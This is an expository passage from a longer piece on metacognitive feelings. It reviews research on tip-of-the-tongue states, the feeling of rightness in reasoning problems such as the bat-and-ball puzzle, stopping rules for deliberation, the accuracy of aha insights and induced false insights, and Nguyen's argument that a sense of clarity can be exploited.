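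The model also explains why people's names are especially hard to recall. Many facts a person knows about bakers, such as that they make bread and get up early, are linked to the word "baker", and their activation adds up. Facts about a man called Baker are linked to the idea of that man, which has only a single link to his name. If that link is weak, no other link can compensate.

Older people report more of these states. Cleary and Schwartz put the rate for people in their eighties at four to five times that of people in their twenties. According to a summary of the 1991 paper on the website Memory Key, the increase begins as early as the mid-thirties and affects the names of people and things but not abstract words. Older people also take longer to find the word, perhaps partly because they are less inclined to search for it.

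But older people also tend to know more words, and so have more words to get stuck on. In *Impact of knowledge and age on tip-of-the-tongue rates*, older adults had more tip-of-the-tongue states than younger and middle-aged ones, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting statistically for how much people knew. This result weakens the case for the model's prediction about ageing but doesn't refute it. Because knowledge increases with age, correcting for knowledge can hide an effect of age, and vocabulary alone seems unlikely to account for a fourfold difference.

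People in a tip-of-the-tongue state often complain that a wrong word keeps coming to mind and blocks the right one. Kornell and Metcalfe tested this idea in 2006, and Cleary and Schwartz take the results to mean that the wrong words result from the state rather than cause it. A person who feels close to a word keeps producing candidates, most of them wrong.

### Why it seems about to come

Brown and McNeill's model and the transmission deficit model both imply that the feeling comes from the missing word itself, because the person has retrieved part of it and senses the rest. Both models are versions of Hart's direct-access view of the feeling of knowing. Bennett Schwartz and Janet Metcalfe argue instead that people infer that the word is close, using the same clues that produce the feeling of knowing. *Tip-of-the-tongue states as metacognition* (Schwartz, 2006) therefore defines the state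 as the feeling that a word will come, not as the temporary failure to retrieve it.

The tip-of-the-tongue feeling does not come only from the missing word, because people can also have it when there is no word to find. In *Illusory Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, Schwartz (1998) showed people pictures of invented animals, only some of which had names. Some participants later felt that an animal's name was on the tip of their tongue even though the animal had never been given one. In a second experiment, he mixed questions with no correct answer into a general-knowledge quiz, and all 31 participants had at least one tip-of-the-tongue state for such a question.

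Defenders of direct access can reply that these people were looking for a real word, but the wrong one. For example, Mercury has no moon, but someone searching for its moon's name may be trying to recall "Titan". Brown and McNeill's students had the state 127 times without accepting the word they heard or finding another, and some of them may have been in this position. The reply works less well for the invented animals, although a participant could have been looking for another animal's name. Even if the reply is right, the feeling is still a poor guide, because it makes people think they know the answer when they don't.

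Evidence from questions that do have answers also supports the inferential account. In experiments by Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim, reusing the prompts produced more tip-of-the-tongue states too.

Even so, a tip-of-the-tongue state is some evidence that a person knows the word. Scientific American reports that people later picked the right answer from several options 55 per cent of the time after a tip-of-the-tongue state and 42 per cent without one. Schwartz and colleagues (2000), in *The phenomenology of real and illusory tip-of-the-tongue states*, found that correct recognition was more likely after a strong state than after a weak one. The inferential account can explain this, since people generally know more about subjects that feel familiar. That explanation doesn't rule out some direct contribution from the word, and neither does the evidence from first letters.

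Huebert and colleagues' results complicate the idea that fragments of a word produce the tip-of-the-tongue feeling. If being in the state makes people offer more guesses, a researcher who finds many fragments alongside a strong feeling can't tell which came first. Each may well influence the other.

### What the state does

Schwartz (2001), in *The relation of tip-of-the-tongue states and retrieval time*, found that people spent longer on questions they failed to answer when they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state than when they weren't. The feeling may prolong the search, but a long search may also bring up enough material to produce the feeling. Evidence about curiosity suggests that the feeling does motivate people. When people tried 82 general-knowledge questions, they asked to see the missing answer far more often if they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state. A different group, in a survey,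 predicted that they would be equally curious about any answer they didn't know, however close it felt.

The state also affects what people believe about the missing word. Cleary and Claxton reported in 2015 that people in the state were more likely to judge that the word was common and that they had earlier seen it in large, dark or clear print. The print had made no difference to whether the state arose, so people seem to have treated the feeling as evidence about the word. In experiments that Cleary published in 2019, people rated a celebrity as more ethical when the name was on the tip of their tongue, and they were more willing to take an unrelated gamble while in the state.

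Trying longer to recall a word can be counterproductive. In 2008 Warriner and Humphreys used definitions to induce tip-of-the-tongue states, made people keep trying for either 10 or 30 seconds, and then gave them the answer. Two days later, those who had tried for longer were more likely to get stuck on the same word again, although they had seen the answer. Warriner and Humphreys concluded that people learn the failure, and that more time in the state makes it more likely to recur. By this reasoning it is better to look the word up quickly, although the feeling makes people want to keep trying. But D'Angelo and Humphreys found in 2015 that people who found the word themselves were less likely to get stuck on it later, so a longer search may still help when it succeeds.

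### The doctrine of concordance

In 1989 the memory researcher Endel Tulving criticised his colleagues for assuming that what people know, do and experience go together. He called this assumption the doctrine of concordance. A 1966 study by Freedman and Landauer, published the same year as Brown and McNeill's, clearly made this assumption. Freedman and Landauer put "tip of the tongue" in their title but never asked anyone about the experience. They inferred it whenever a person failed to recall an answer and later recognised it.

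Schwartz uses the tip-of-the-tongue state as a case against the doctrine, because the feeling and the retrieval failure can each occur without the other. His participants had the feeling when there was nothing to retrieve. When they did not have it, they still recognised 42 per cent of the answers. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, but others were probably answers they knew and could not recall, yet did not feel close to recalling. Lorazepam, a sedative, can also separate the two. In 2007 Bacon and colleagues gave it to people before a general-knowledge test. Those who took it gave as many answers as people who hadn't, but more of their answers were wrong, and they felt a word was on the tip of their tongue only after learning their answer was incorrect.

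*Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* (2025) argues that parts of memory research still assume that what people experience matches the underlying cognitive process. Studies of ageing, for instance, often count reported tip-of-the-tongue states to measure how often the links between meaning and sound fail. If an eighty-year-old reports more of these states than a twenty-year-old, her links may be weaker, or she may feel more often that she ought to know the answer. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher has to test whether the word is in her memory and ask separately what she feels.

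## The feeling of rightness and how people decide to stop thinking

Once an answer comes to mind, a person can accept it or keep thinking. Psychologists often study this choice with the bat-and-ball problem, which Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) stated in cents. Someone pays 110 cents for a bat and a ball, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. People have to work out the price of the ball. It is 5 cents, but most people say 10, which would make the bat cost 110 cents and the total 120.

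Most people who get this wrong are capable of solving it. Dual-process theories explain the mistake by distinguishing fast thinking, which is automatic and takes little effort, from slow thinking, which is deliberate and relies heavily on working memory. In the best-known version, fast thinking always supplies an answer first, and slow thinking sometimes follows and corrects it. Someone who says 10 cents has stopped at the first stage. The theory leaves open why people rethink some answers and not others.

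### The feeling that comes with a fast answer

In 2009 the psychologist Valerie Thompson proposed that fast thinking produces a feeling of rightness along with the answer. If the feeling is strong, the person keeps the answer and stops thinking about it. If it is weak, the person is more likely to think again. Ackerman and Thompson, in the review *Meta-Reasoning* (2017), see an apparent paradox in this, because people would then start and stop their most deliberate thinking in response to cues they aren't aware of.

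According to this proposal, people accept the answer of 10 cents without checking it because it feels right. Ackerman and Thompson mention two other possibilities. The answer may feel only moderately right but still meet the person's standard, or the person may not think the problem is worth more time.

### The two-response experiments

To test the proposal, Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook needed to record people's first answers before they rethought them. In *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (2011), participants gave the answer to each problem that came to mind straight away and rated how right it felt. They then saw the problem again and took as long as they liked to give a final answer. This two-response method measures how quickly the first answer came, how right it felt, how long the person spent rethinking it, and whether they changed it.

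The researchers ran a separate experiment for each of four kinds of problem. One used conditional statements. For example, if everyone who glebs is brandup, and a certain person is brandup, it doesn't follow that this person glebs, because people might be brandup for other reasons. Another used a longer version of these problems, with three terms.

The third kind of problem tests whether people neglect base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, give the example of an event with 995 IT technicians and 5 professional boxers. People who are told only that one guest is strong tend to guess that the guest is a boxer, although a technician is much more likely.

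In the last experiment, people judged whether the conclusion of a syllogism followed from two statements about groups. If some artists are beekeepers and all chemists are artists, it doesn't follow that some beekeepers are chemists, though it may seem to. The beekeeping artists could all be painters.

The results were similar for all four. First answers felt more right when they came quickly. The more right an answer felt, the less time people spent rethinking it and the less likely they were to change it, though they rarely changed their answers at all. The feeling predicted rethinking and changes much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. In a book chapter also called *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) describe the correlation between confidence and accuracy as modest on simple tasks and note that it can be zero on difficult ones.

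The method depends on people's first answer being the first that came to mind. Thompson's team asked participants to confirm that it was, and discarded the few trials on which they said it wasn't. Bago and De Neys object that people may not know which of their thoughts came first. Later experimenters therefore set a tight deadline for the first answer, or had people do a second task at the same time, to limit slow thinking. Ackerman and Thompson say there is also good evidence that giving a first answer doesn't change the final one.

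A more serious worry is that rating an answer may change how a person thinks about it. In the doctoral thesis *On Spoken Confidence*, Stewart (2025) compared people who had to state their confidence with people who could show it only through their choices. The two groups differed substantially in their monitoring but only slightly in their behaviour. So the ratings probably don't produce the link between weak feelings and further thought, although they may not accurately reflect what people would have felt if nobody had asked.

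### Why a fluent wrong answer escapes review

The answer of 10 cents comes quickly because, according to De Neys and colleagues, people replace "the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball" with "the bat costs 100 cents", which leaves an easy subtraction. They do the subtraction correctly, and their sense that it went smoothly is accurate, but they have answered a different question.

The 2011 syllogism experiment shows how a shortcut can produce this effect. Chater and Oaksford had earlier proposed that people choose a conclusion by copying the less informative of the two words "all" and "some". In the artists and beekeepers example, the rule gives "some beekeepers are chemists". When a conclusion fitted the rule, participants evaluated it faster, felt more sure of their answer, and spent less time reconsidering it. The rule does not depend on whether a conclusion is valid, so this extra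 confidence was no sign that the answer was correct.

These results are correlations, and people might answer quickly because they already feel sure. In 2010, Topolinski and Reber tested whether speed itself makes an answer feel right by controlling the timing. They showed people a problem, such as an anagram or an equation, followed by a proposed solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. People were more likely to accept a solution that appeared after 50 milliseconds than one that appeared after 150 or 300, whether or not it was correct. The delay was unrelated to whether the solution was correct, so the speed itself must have made it seem right.

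Fluency can also mislead people before they have an answer. HIWEN is harder to unscramble into "whine" than HNWEI is, but people judge it to be easier, probably because they can pronounce it. Familiar subject matter similarly makes people more confident about logic problems, although their background knowledge may bias them towards a conclusion that doesn't follow.

The feeling of rightness seems to depend on how easily the answer itself comes to mind, rather than on other kinds of ease. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, compared the speed of the first answer with how easy the problem was to read, and found that speed predicted how right the answer felt. Ackerman and Thompson conclude from this and other work that hard-to-read print neither makes reasoning problems seem harder nor makes them harder,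 although an early study had suggested that it might improve people's answers. Stewart (2019), in *Speed of Response does not Affect Feelings of Rightness in Reasoning*, concluded that the feeling doesn't depend on how long a person takes over the whole response.

People rely on such cues partly because they usually can't check whether a conclusion they have just reached is correct. The cues are also often useful. For example, problems that suggest two conflicting answers are harder, and people feel less sure of their answers to them.

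Doubt can also be a good guide outside the laboratory. PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam* reports a study in which psychology students marked each answer in a real exam as a guess or as known. When they changed an answer, the new one was correct more often than not. On the questions they were least sure about, their first answers were wrong more than half the time. The students chose which answers to change, so the study doesn't show that changing the others would have helped.

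### Whether people sense their own mistakes

People who give a wrong answer because it feels right still seem to notice that something is amiss, which they shouldn't if the feeling lets the answer escape review. The psychologist Wim De Neys has spent years testing this with pairs of problems. In one version of the base-rate problem, the numbers point to a technician and the description to a boxer. In the other, 995 of the guests are boxers, so both point the same way. People who wrongly say "boxer" in the first version take longer and are less confident than people answering the second, and they show more activity in brain regions that researchers associate with detecting conflict. People who say 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem are also less confident in that answer than in their answer to a version without the trap.

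De Neys concludes that people who answer wrongly often register that something conflicts with their answer, even if they can't say what. Other researchers dispute parts of this evidence, because slower answers don't show that people feel anything, and an average can hide the fact that some people notice the conflict and others don't.

In *Feelings of error in reasoning*, Gangemi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Mancini (2015) asked people directly about the feeling of error. They gave 145 Italian students the bat-and-ball problem, but half got a version about a stamp and an envelope because few Italians know baseball. The students also solved an easy problem, in which a magazine costs €2 and a magazine and a banana together cost €2.90. After each problem, they read a description of an unpleasant sensation of not behaving exactly as one should and rated how strongly they had felt it, for a total score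 from 0 to 24. In a second study, 148 students chose between the tempting answer and the correct one instead of working out their own.

| | Feeling of error, hard problem | Feeling of error, easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer, hard problem wrong | 16.5 | 2.0 |
| Own answer, hard problem right | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| Choice of two, hard problem wrong | 14.2 | 1.4 |
| Choice of two, hard problem right | 11.3 | 1.2 |

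In the first study 30 per cent of the students solved the hard problem, and in the second 34 per cent. In both studies, those who got it wrong had a stronger feeling of error. Their feeling-of-error scores on the easy problem were about the same as everyone else's, so they weren't simply more prone to doubt. But the students who got the hard problem right also had far higher scores on it than on the easy one, so the feeling partly reflects how tricky a problem seems. The feeling also distinguished right from wrong answers less well when students saw both options, perhaps because the tempting answer made even the correct one seem doubtful.

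The questionnaire may have created some of the feeling. The students had finished the problem when they read about the unpleasant sensation, and the description could have made them doubt an answer they had been content with. Ackerman and Thompson add that the students had no chance to revise, so the study can't show whether a feeling of error makes people think again. The feeling of error may also be just a very weak feeling of rightness. In *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*, Cortial, Prado and Caparos consider whether feelings of rightness, error and uncertainty trigger slow thinking, and examine what emotion contributes.

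Even on a cautious reading, these results change Thompson's explanation of the bat-and-ball mistake, because people may leave a wrong answer unchecked even when it doesn't feel entirely right. Suppose a woman is 95 per cent sure of her answer to the easy problem and 80 per cent sure of "10 cents", and thinks again only when she is less than 70 per cent sure. She has registered the difficulty, but she still won't check her answer. To predict whether people will stop thinking, one therefore needs to know how sure they want to be as well as how sure they feel.

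### When the first answer is already correct

The standard dual-process account also implies that people who solve a misleading problem first think of the wrong answer and then correct it. The older evidence doesn't establish this. Evans and Curtis-Holmes found in 2005 that people who had only two seconds to answer made more mistakes, and De Neys found in 2006 that correct answers took longer than wrong ones. But someone who takes longer over a correct answer may never have considered the wrong one.

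Bago and De Neys tested the order directly, using the two-response method with syllogisms and base-rate problems. They ran four experiments designed to keep people from thinking slowly before their first answer. In the first, they only told people to answer as fast as possible. They set a strict deadline in the second, gave people a competing mental task in the third, and did both in the fourth. In all four, people often gave the correct answer first, quickly and with high confidence, even though the problem also suggested a wrong answer.

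An experiment by Handley and colleagues provides similar evidence. They asked people to judge only whether a conclusion was believable, not whether it was logical. People still took longer and made more mistakes when the conclusion's believability conflicted with its validity, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." They seem to have processed the logic without trying to.

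Bago and De Neys propose that fast thinking produces several answers of different strengths, and that the answers' relative strength determines how well a person reasons. Thompson developed her proposal about the feeling of rightness within the older theory, but it doesn't depend on that theory. If two answers come to mind at once, the person still has to settle on one or think further, and problems that prompt conflicting answers could lower the feeling of rightness because the answers are similar in strength. The new model does make slow thinking less important for correcting answers. If people rarely change their answers, those who end up correct mostly started out correct, and making everyone think longer may help less than the older theory suggests.

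The Moses illusion raises the same issues without arithmetic or formal logic. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. On the usual account, people who fall for this don't sense their mistake, and only deliberate thought can correct it. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) tested this account in three experiments, in which people gave their first answer under time pressure and while doing a competing task, and concluded that the account needs revision.

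### A standard that falls with time

Thompson's proposal covers problems that suggest an answer at once. Other problems take longer, such as finding the word that forms a compound or phrase with "rocking", "wheel" and "high" ("chair"). In 2014 the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman studied how people decide when to stop working on such puzzles. She asked them to rate their confidence every few seconds until they settled on an answer, and then once more. The first rating was a good predictor of how long they would spend on the puzzle.

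Confidence tends to rise as people work on a problem, sometimes in a sudden jump when the solution comes as an insight. Yet people are usually less sure of answers that took them longer. Fluency might explain this, because a slow answer feels less right. Ackerman's diminishing criterion model proposes instead that people lower their standards. Early on they answer only if they are very confident, and the longer they have worked, the less confidence they require. The rising ratings support her model, because if time alone reduced confidence, it should fall as a person works.

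Suppose that a man is 50 per cent confident when he starts a puzzle and gains 3 points every 10 seconds. At first he would answer only if he were 80 per cent confident, but this bar drops by 5 points every 10 seconds. After *t* seconds, his confidence is 50 + 0.3*t* and his bar is 80 − 0.5*t*. He answers when they meet:

50 + 0.3*t* = 80 − 0.5*t*

0.8*t* = 30

*t* = 37.5 seconds

His confidence is then 50 + 0.3 × 37.5 ≈ 61 per cent. He is more confident than when he started, but he is giving an answer he would have rejected then.

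He could also follow one of two other rules, either waiting until he is 80 per cent confident, however long that takes, or answering after 60 seconds, whatever his confidence. The table gives when he would answer and how confident he would be under each rule, for this puzzle, for an easier one on which he gains 6 points every 10 seconds, and for one on which he makes no progress.

| Gain every 10 seconds | Falling bar | Fixed bar of 80% | Time limit of 60 seconds |
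|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 27 seconds, 66% | 50 seconds, 80% | 60 seconds, 86% |
| 3 points | 38 seconds, 61% | 100 seconds, 80% | 60 seconds, 68% |
| None | 60 seconds, 50% | Never answers | 60 seconds, 50% |

He would be equally confident in every answer if his bar were fixed, and he would spend the same time on every puzzle if he had only a time limit. Only the falling bar would make him take different times and feel less sure of his slower answers, as Ackerman's participants did. Some of them gave answers in which they were only 20 per cent confident, even when they could have said "I don't know". Someone with a fixed bar and a time limit could also give a few such answers, but they would all come at the limit, after a run of confident ones, whereas with a falling bar confidence would decline gradually.

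A falling bar means that someone who makes no progress will eventually stop, whereas a fixed bar would keep them at it indefinitely. The rule is also simple to follow. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* notes that finding the best way to spend one's thinking time itself takes so much computation that a founder of this line of research abandoned the attempt. But the rule can make people stop too early. If the man had continued for about another minute, he would have reached 80 per cent.

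People also deliberate for too long. They often gather more information than they need for a decision, even when it is useless and they have to pay for it. Ackerman and Thompson suggest that people keep going until they reach a certain level of confidence, and that extra information raises their confidence whether or not it is relevant.

### Learned habits or a dedicated system

The philosophers Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers argued in 2012 against the idea that people have a special system for supervising their reasoning, an impression that research on the feeling of rightness can give. According to *Metacognition*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, they hold that people manage their reasoning with strategies learned from their own experience and their culture. A schoolchild, for example, learns to check a sum by doing it backwards, and a scientist learns to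 look for other explanations of a result. Fletcher and Carruthers suggest that when people do monitor themselves, they use the same system they use to work out what others are thinking, which evolved for social purposes.

Research on why some people reason better than others fits this view. *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*, a blog post that takes Carruthers's side, cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who attributes the differences to general problem-solving ability, a disposition to reflect, and learned knowledge of how to reason, but not to a separate talent for monitoring. Ackerman and Thompson report that people who are confident on one reasoning task tend to be confident on others, but that their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones is less consistent across tasks. If a single system did the monitoring, one might expect that ability to carry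 over.

The main reply is that habits need a trigger. Someone who has learned to check an answer when in doubt must first be in doubt, and nobody seems to have taught people to trust a solution because it appeared a tenth of a second sooner. Much of the objection remains, though, because a feeling that arises from ordinary fluency doesn't require a dedicated system either. The two sides may not be far apart, since Ackerman and Thompson cite Fletcher and Carruthers as sharing a view similar to Thompson's, that the question of when people engage in slow thinking is about metacognition.

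When people draw a conclusion, they usually have some sense that it follows from what they already accept. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that this sense is an epistemic feeling. Describing inference as a chain of thoughts that merely cause one another would leave the sense out, and attempts to explain it as an explicit belief about each step haven't worked. If Shea is right, people can't monitor their reasoning through learned strategies alone, because applying a strategy also involves drawing conclusions. He argues partly by analogy with memory and other processes in which psychologists have already found such feelings.

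*Knowing Ourselves Together* argues that cultural learning matters most in the development of metacognition, though infants may also inherit a basic capacity for monitoring that doesn't involve explicit thoughts about their own minds. Attempts to teach adults better monitoring have had mixed results. In one study that Ackerman and Thompson describe, university students who learned how to solve difficult syllogisms became less overconfident but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

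## The sense of understanding and the experience of insight

Someone who has checked the sum can feel sure that the ball costs 5 cents and still not see why 10 cents was so tempting. She gets the sense of understanding when she notices that 10 cents is the right answer to an easier question. The feeling of rightness concerns a single answer, whereas the sense of understanding concerns how several things fit together, as when someone grasps why a marriage failed or how a lock works.

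The sense of understanding also tends to end inquiry, and it can cut off a wider range of questions than the feeling of rightness does. Someone who feels that she understands why her firm is losing money may stop asking about the whole matter. The sense of understanding is also harder to test, because experimenters can mark an answer right or wrong but have no comparable standard for how well someone understands a failing firm.

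### A reward for finding explanations

In 1998 the psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed that people have a drive to find out what causes what, and that the pleasure of an explanation satisfies it. She was thinking mainly of children and scientists. A review of the collection *Explanation and Cognition* summarises her analogy, in which explanation is to forming theories as orgasm is to reproduction. *Explanations as orgasms*, a post on the Cognition and Culture blog, describes two feelings, the "hmm" of curiosity that starts the search and the "aha" of pleasure at finding an explanation. The post questions Gopnik's picture of children as little scientists, but the idea of a reward doesn't depend on that picture.

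The analogy also allows for pleasure without the result it normally serves. Just as people enjoy sex that produces no children, they can presumably enjoy an explanation that is false. Gopnik accepted that the link between the feeling and the process behind it is contingent. Her proposal therefore explains why people want explanations, but leaves open how often the satisfying ones are correct.

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, the philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argues that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. People take the feeling as a sign of a good explanation and are more likely to accept explanations that produce it, but bad explanations can produce it and good ones can fail to. Trout attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that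 one could have predicted it. For example, a man who reads that a bank collapsed because it expanded too fast may feel that he understands the collapse. He might have felt the same if he had read that it expanded too slowly, because he already knew that the bank had collapsed and either explanation makes the collapse seem inevitable.

There is good evidence that people are overconfident about their understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) describes experiments by Frank Keil and colleagues which suggest that people routinely overestimate how deeply they understand things. But a badly calibrated feeling of understanding may still be stronger when people do understand than when they don't. The best data on whether it is concern the aha experience, a sharp form of the feeling.

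### How often insights are right

Insight, or an aha experience, is when a solution arrives suddenly and seems obviously correct. *Hints and the Aha-Accuracy Effect in Insight Problem Solving* (Strickland, Wiley and Ohlsson, 2022) describes an early attempt to measure it. In 1987 Metcalfe and Wiebe asked people to rate every ten seconds how close they felt to a solution, from 0 for cold to 10 for hot. On ordinary mathematical and logical problems, the ratings climbed gradually before a correct answer. On problems that tend to mislead people at first, the ratings stayed low until just before a correct answer, then jumped.

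Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, asked whether answers that come by insight deserve the confidence people have in them. They ran four experiments, each with a different kind of puzzle. According to a university news release by Frank Otto, *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*, participants had 15 or 16 seconds for each puzzle and pressed a button as soon as they thought they had solved it. They then said the answer and reported whether it had come by insight or by deliberate analysis.

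| Puzzle | Example | Insight answers right | Analytic answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a word that goes with three others | Crab, pine, sauce (apple) | 94% | 78% |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word | 98% | 92% |
| Rebus | DECI SION (split decision) | 79% | 63% |
| Broken-up drawing | Name the object | 78% | 42% |

The three experiments with words had 38, 51 and 110 participants. Other researchers have found the same pattern. Strickland and colleagues list eleven experiments, including these three, and in all of them people were right more often when they had an aha, by between 6 and 60 percentage points.

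Part of the gap comes from guessing. Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight arrives complete or not at all, whereas someone working through a puzzle step by step always has a half-finished idea to offer when time runs short. Consistent with this, 34 per cent of the answers given in the last five seconds of the word puzzles were wrong, compared with 10 per cent of earlier answers, and most of the late wrong answers were analytic. People who relied more on insight tended to miss the deadline rather than answer wrongly. John Kounios, one of the researchers, advises waiting for an insight when one needs a really creative idea, but the percentages in the table leave out puzzles on which people waited for an insight that never came.

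The label may also depend on confidence. Strickland and colleagues gave participants a common definition, in which someone having an aha is "relatively confident" of the solution without having to check it. So people who report an aha are partly reporting that they feel sure, and some of the link between insight and accuracy may be the ordinary link between confidence and accuracy. *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, a set of three studies, found that the aha was associated with correct answers even on problems that researchers don't regard as insight problems, though it acknowledges that its data can't separate the feeling from the way of solving the problem.

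Answers that come with an aha can be more accurate than those reached by analysis and still be wrong most of the time. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, more than 400 people did three kinds of word puzzle. Insight answers were more accurate than analytic ones on all three, but on the hardest kind, only 38 per cent of the insight answers were right, compared with 19 per cent of the analytic ones.

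An answer can also be right without an aha. Strickland and colleagues gave 101 people false sums in Roman numerals made of matchsticks to correct by moving one stick. Some got a hint that a V can become an X. On the problems that needed this move, they were often right without an aha, presumably because they only had to apply the hint. Without the hint, aha answers were right 76 per cent of the time and others 59 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 46 people and six problems, I wouldn't read that as evidence that aha answers lose their advantage in accuracy on puzzles without words.

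### Producing the feeling artificially

If insights are usually right, people have reason to trust ideas that come with a feeling of insight. Experimenters can exploit that trust by inducing the feeling. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 study in which people more often judged a statement true if it contained an irrelevant anagram that gave them an aha moment.

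Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, tested whether an aha from solving an anagram makes a claim seem truer, using claims that nobody can prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". The last word appeared scrambled, as "oinliusl", and participants had 15 seconds to solve it. They then saw the whole claim, rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and only afterwards said whether they had had an aha. The study used two samples of 1,500 people, the second to check the first. Claims with an aha averaged 7.21 in the first sample and 7.34 in the second, while claims without one averaged 6.35 and 6.52. Ease alone probably doesn't explain this, because the aha made a difference even among anagrams that people had solved.

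People who liked a claim may then have remembered solving the anagram as more of an aha moment. To address this, Laukkonen and colleagues ran a second experiment in which one group solved each anagram, then waited ten seconds before seeing the claim.

| | Truth rating after an aha | Truth rating without an aha |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram inside the claim | 7.54 | 6.60 |
| Anagram, ten-second wait, then claim | 6.20 | 6.02 |

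Both groups answered the questions in the same order, so if liking a claim had led people to report an aha, the second group should have shown the difference too, but it didn't. However, besides not having to wait, the first group had completed the sentence themselves, so some of their ahas may have been about the claim and not just the letters. Completing the sentence may itself raise ratings, because two further groups, who rated the claims before solving any related anagram, averaged about 5.9, well below the first group's 6.60 for claims without an aha. Among correctly solved anagrams, the aha's effect also didn't differ significantly between the group that waited and the group that didn't. The aha probably adds something to belief, but less than one point on a twelve-point scale.

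When those participants had an aha, they had usually solved the anagram correctly, and the feeling then carried over to something next to it. Grimmer and colleagues induced ahas for wrong answers. They showed 150 students lists of ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", followed by anagrams. Some anagrams were misleading, such as the letters of "endanger" arranged to look like "gardener". Students gave a wrong answer with an aha on 37 per cent of the misleading anagrams and on 7 to 9 per cent of the others. In a second experiment with 150 people online, the rate was 24 per cent when the list and the letter arrangement both suggested the wrong word, 12 per cent with only the list, and 7 per cent with only the arrangement.

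False insights felt almost as strong as correct ones. Students rated the strength of their false insights at 5.8 out of 10 and their correct ones at 6.1, while online participants gave ratings of 5.4 and 6.1. The difference was reliable in both experiments, so the strength of the feeling is some guide to accuracy. This fits a result that Laukkonen and colleagues cite, in which people squeezed a device during an aha, and the harder they squeezed, the more likely they were to be right. But a difference this small is of little use to a person who has a single aha and nothing to compare it with.

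### Fit with what one already believes

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that the better an idea fits what a person already knows, the stronger the aha experience it brings. Much of the work of finding the idea happens outside awareness, so the feeling is the only sign of it the person gets. *Where Does Eureka Come From* offers some support. Hints that participants couldn't report nearly doubled the odds that they would describe a correct answer as an insight.

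This would explain both sets of results. Suppose a woman has an aha whenever an answer fits what she has in mind. On ordinary puzzles she gives 70 right answers, of which 63 fit, and 30 wrong ones, of which 6 fit. She has 69 ahas, and 91 per cent of them come with right answers. An experimenter then primes her with misleading words, so that she gives 30 right answers, of which 6 fit, and 70 wrong ones, of which 63 fit. She again has 69 ahas, but only 9 per cent of them come with right answers. She would notice no difference, because fit produced the feeling both times. The feeling of knowing fails in a similar way when a question brings mostly wrong answers to mind.

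The proposal is plausible, but neither experiment measured how well an idea fitted people's beliefs. Grimmer and colleagues manipulated words that students had heard a minute earlier, which are very different from convictions. The proposal explains the result with anagrams inside claims only if people are also bad at telling what an aha is about, because "illusion" fitted its letters and the feeling still raised the rating of the claim.

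Evidence about insight outside the laboratory is mostly anecdotal. The mathematician Yitang Zhang said of his famous result about prime numbers that he "immediately realized that it would work", though he took months to prove it. John Nash, another mathematician, believed for a time that aliens had recruited him to save the world. Asked why, he said that these ideas had come to him in the same way as his mathematical ones, so he took them seriously.

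### Clarity as a reason to stop

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, argues that other people can exploit the feeling of understanding, which he calls the sense of clarity. People have limited time and can never be certain they have thought enough about everyday questions, such as whom to vote for, so they need a rough rule for when to move on. Nguyen supposes that they commonly keep thinking while they feel confused and stop when things feel clear. Clarity can have this effect just by making a question a lower priority than others, without settling it for good. Anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can therefore get people to stop before they find the flaws in an idea.

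According to Nguyen, clarity can be faked by imitating what understanding lets people do. Someone who understands a subject can sort its parts easily, see connections, come up with new explanations and pass them on. A conspiracy theory offers all of this, with a ready explanation for every event and a category for every person. Its inventor has an easier task than an honest teacher, whose account must be accurate as well as clear. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest QAnon as an example of a related process, since its followers pieced together vague clues for themselves, which may have given them one aha after another.

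Nguyen's other case does not require anyone to mislead on purpose. Institutions reduce complicated values to numbers for good administrative reasons, and the numbers then seem clearer than the values did. Someone who counts her steps knows exactly how many she took today, and may stop asking whether she is healthy.

Nguyen thinks it is often unfair to blame such mistakes on people for being gullible or believing what comforts them, as many writers do. A person with limited time is reasonable to use some such signal, and using it makes her vulnerable. He replies on similar grounds to Trout, who would have scientists largely ignore the feeling and look at whether a theory's predictions come true. Nguyen grants that this may suit a community that can work on a question for generations, but it doesn't help someone who has to vote in a few days.

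Nguyen offers the stopping rule as a hypothesis, and his argument for it is that it would explain a range of observations about echo chambers and metrics. The experiments on insight measured accuracy and belief, but didn't record whether people stopped inquiring. The closest evidence is that the feeling of rightness goes with less rethinking, though the studies used small problems.

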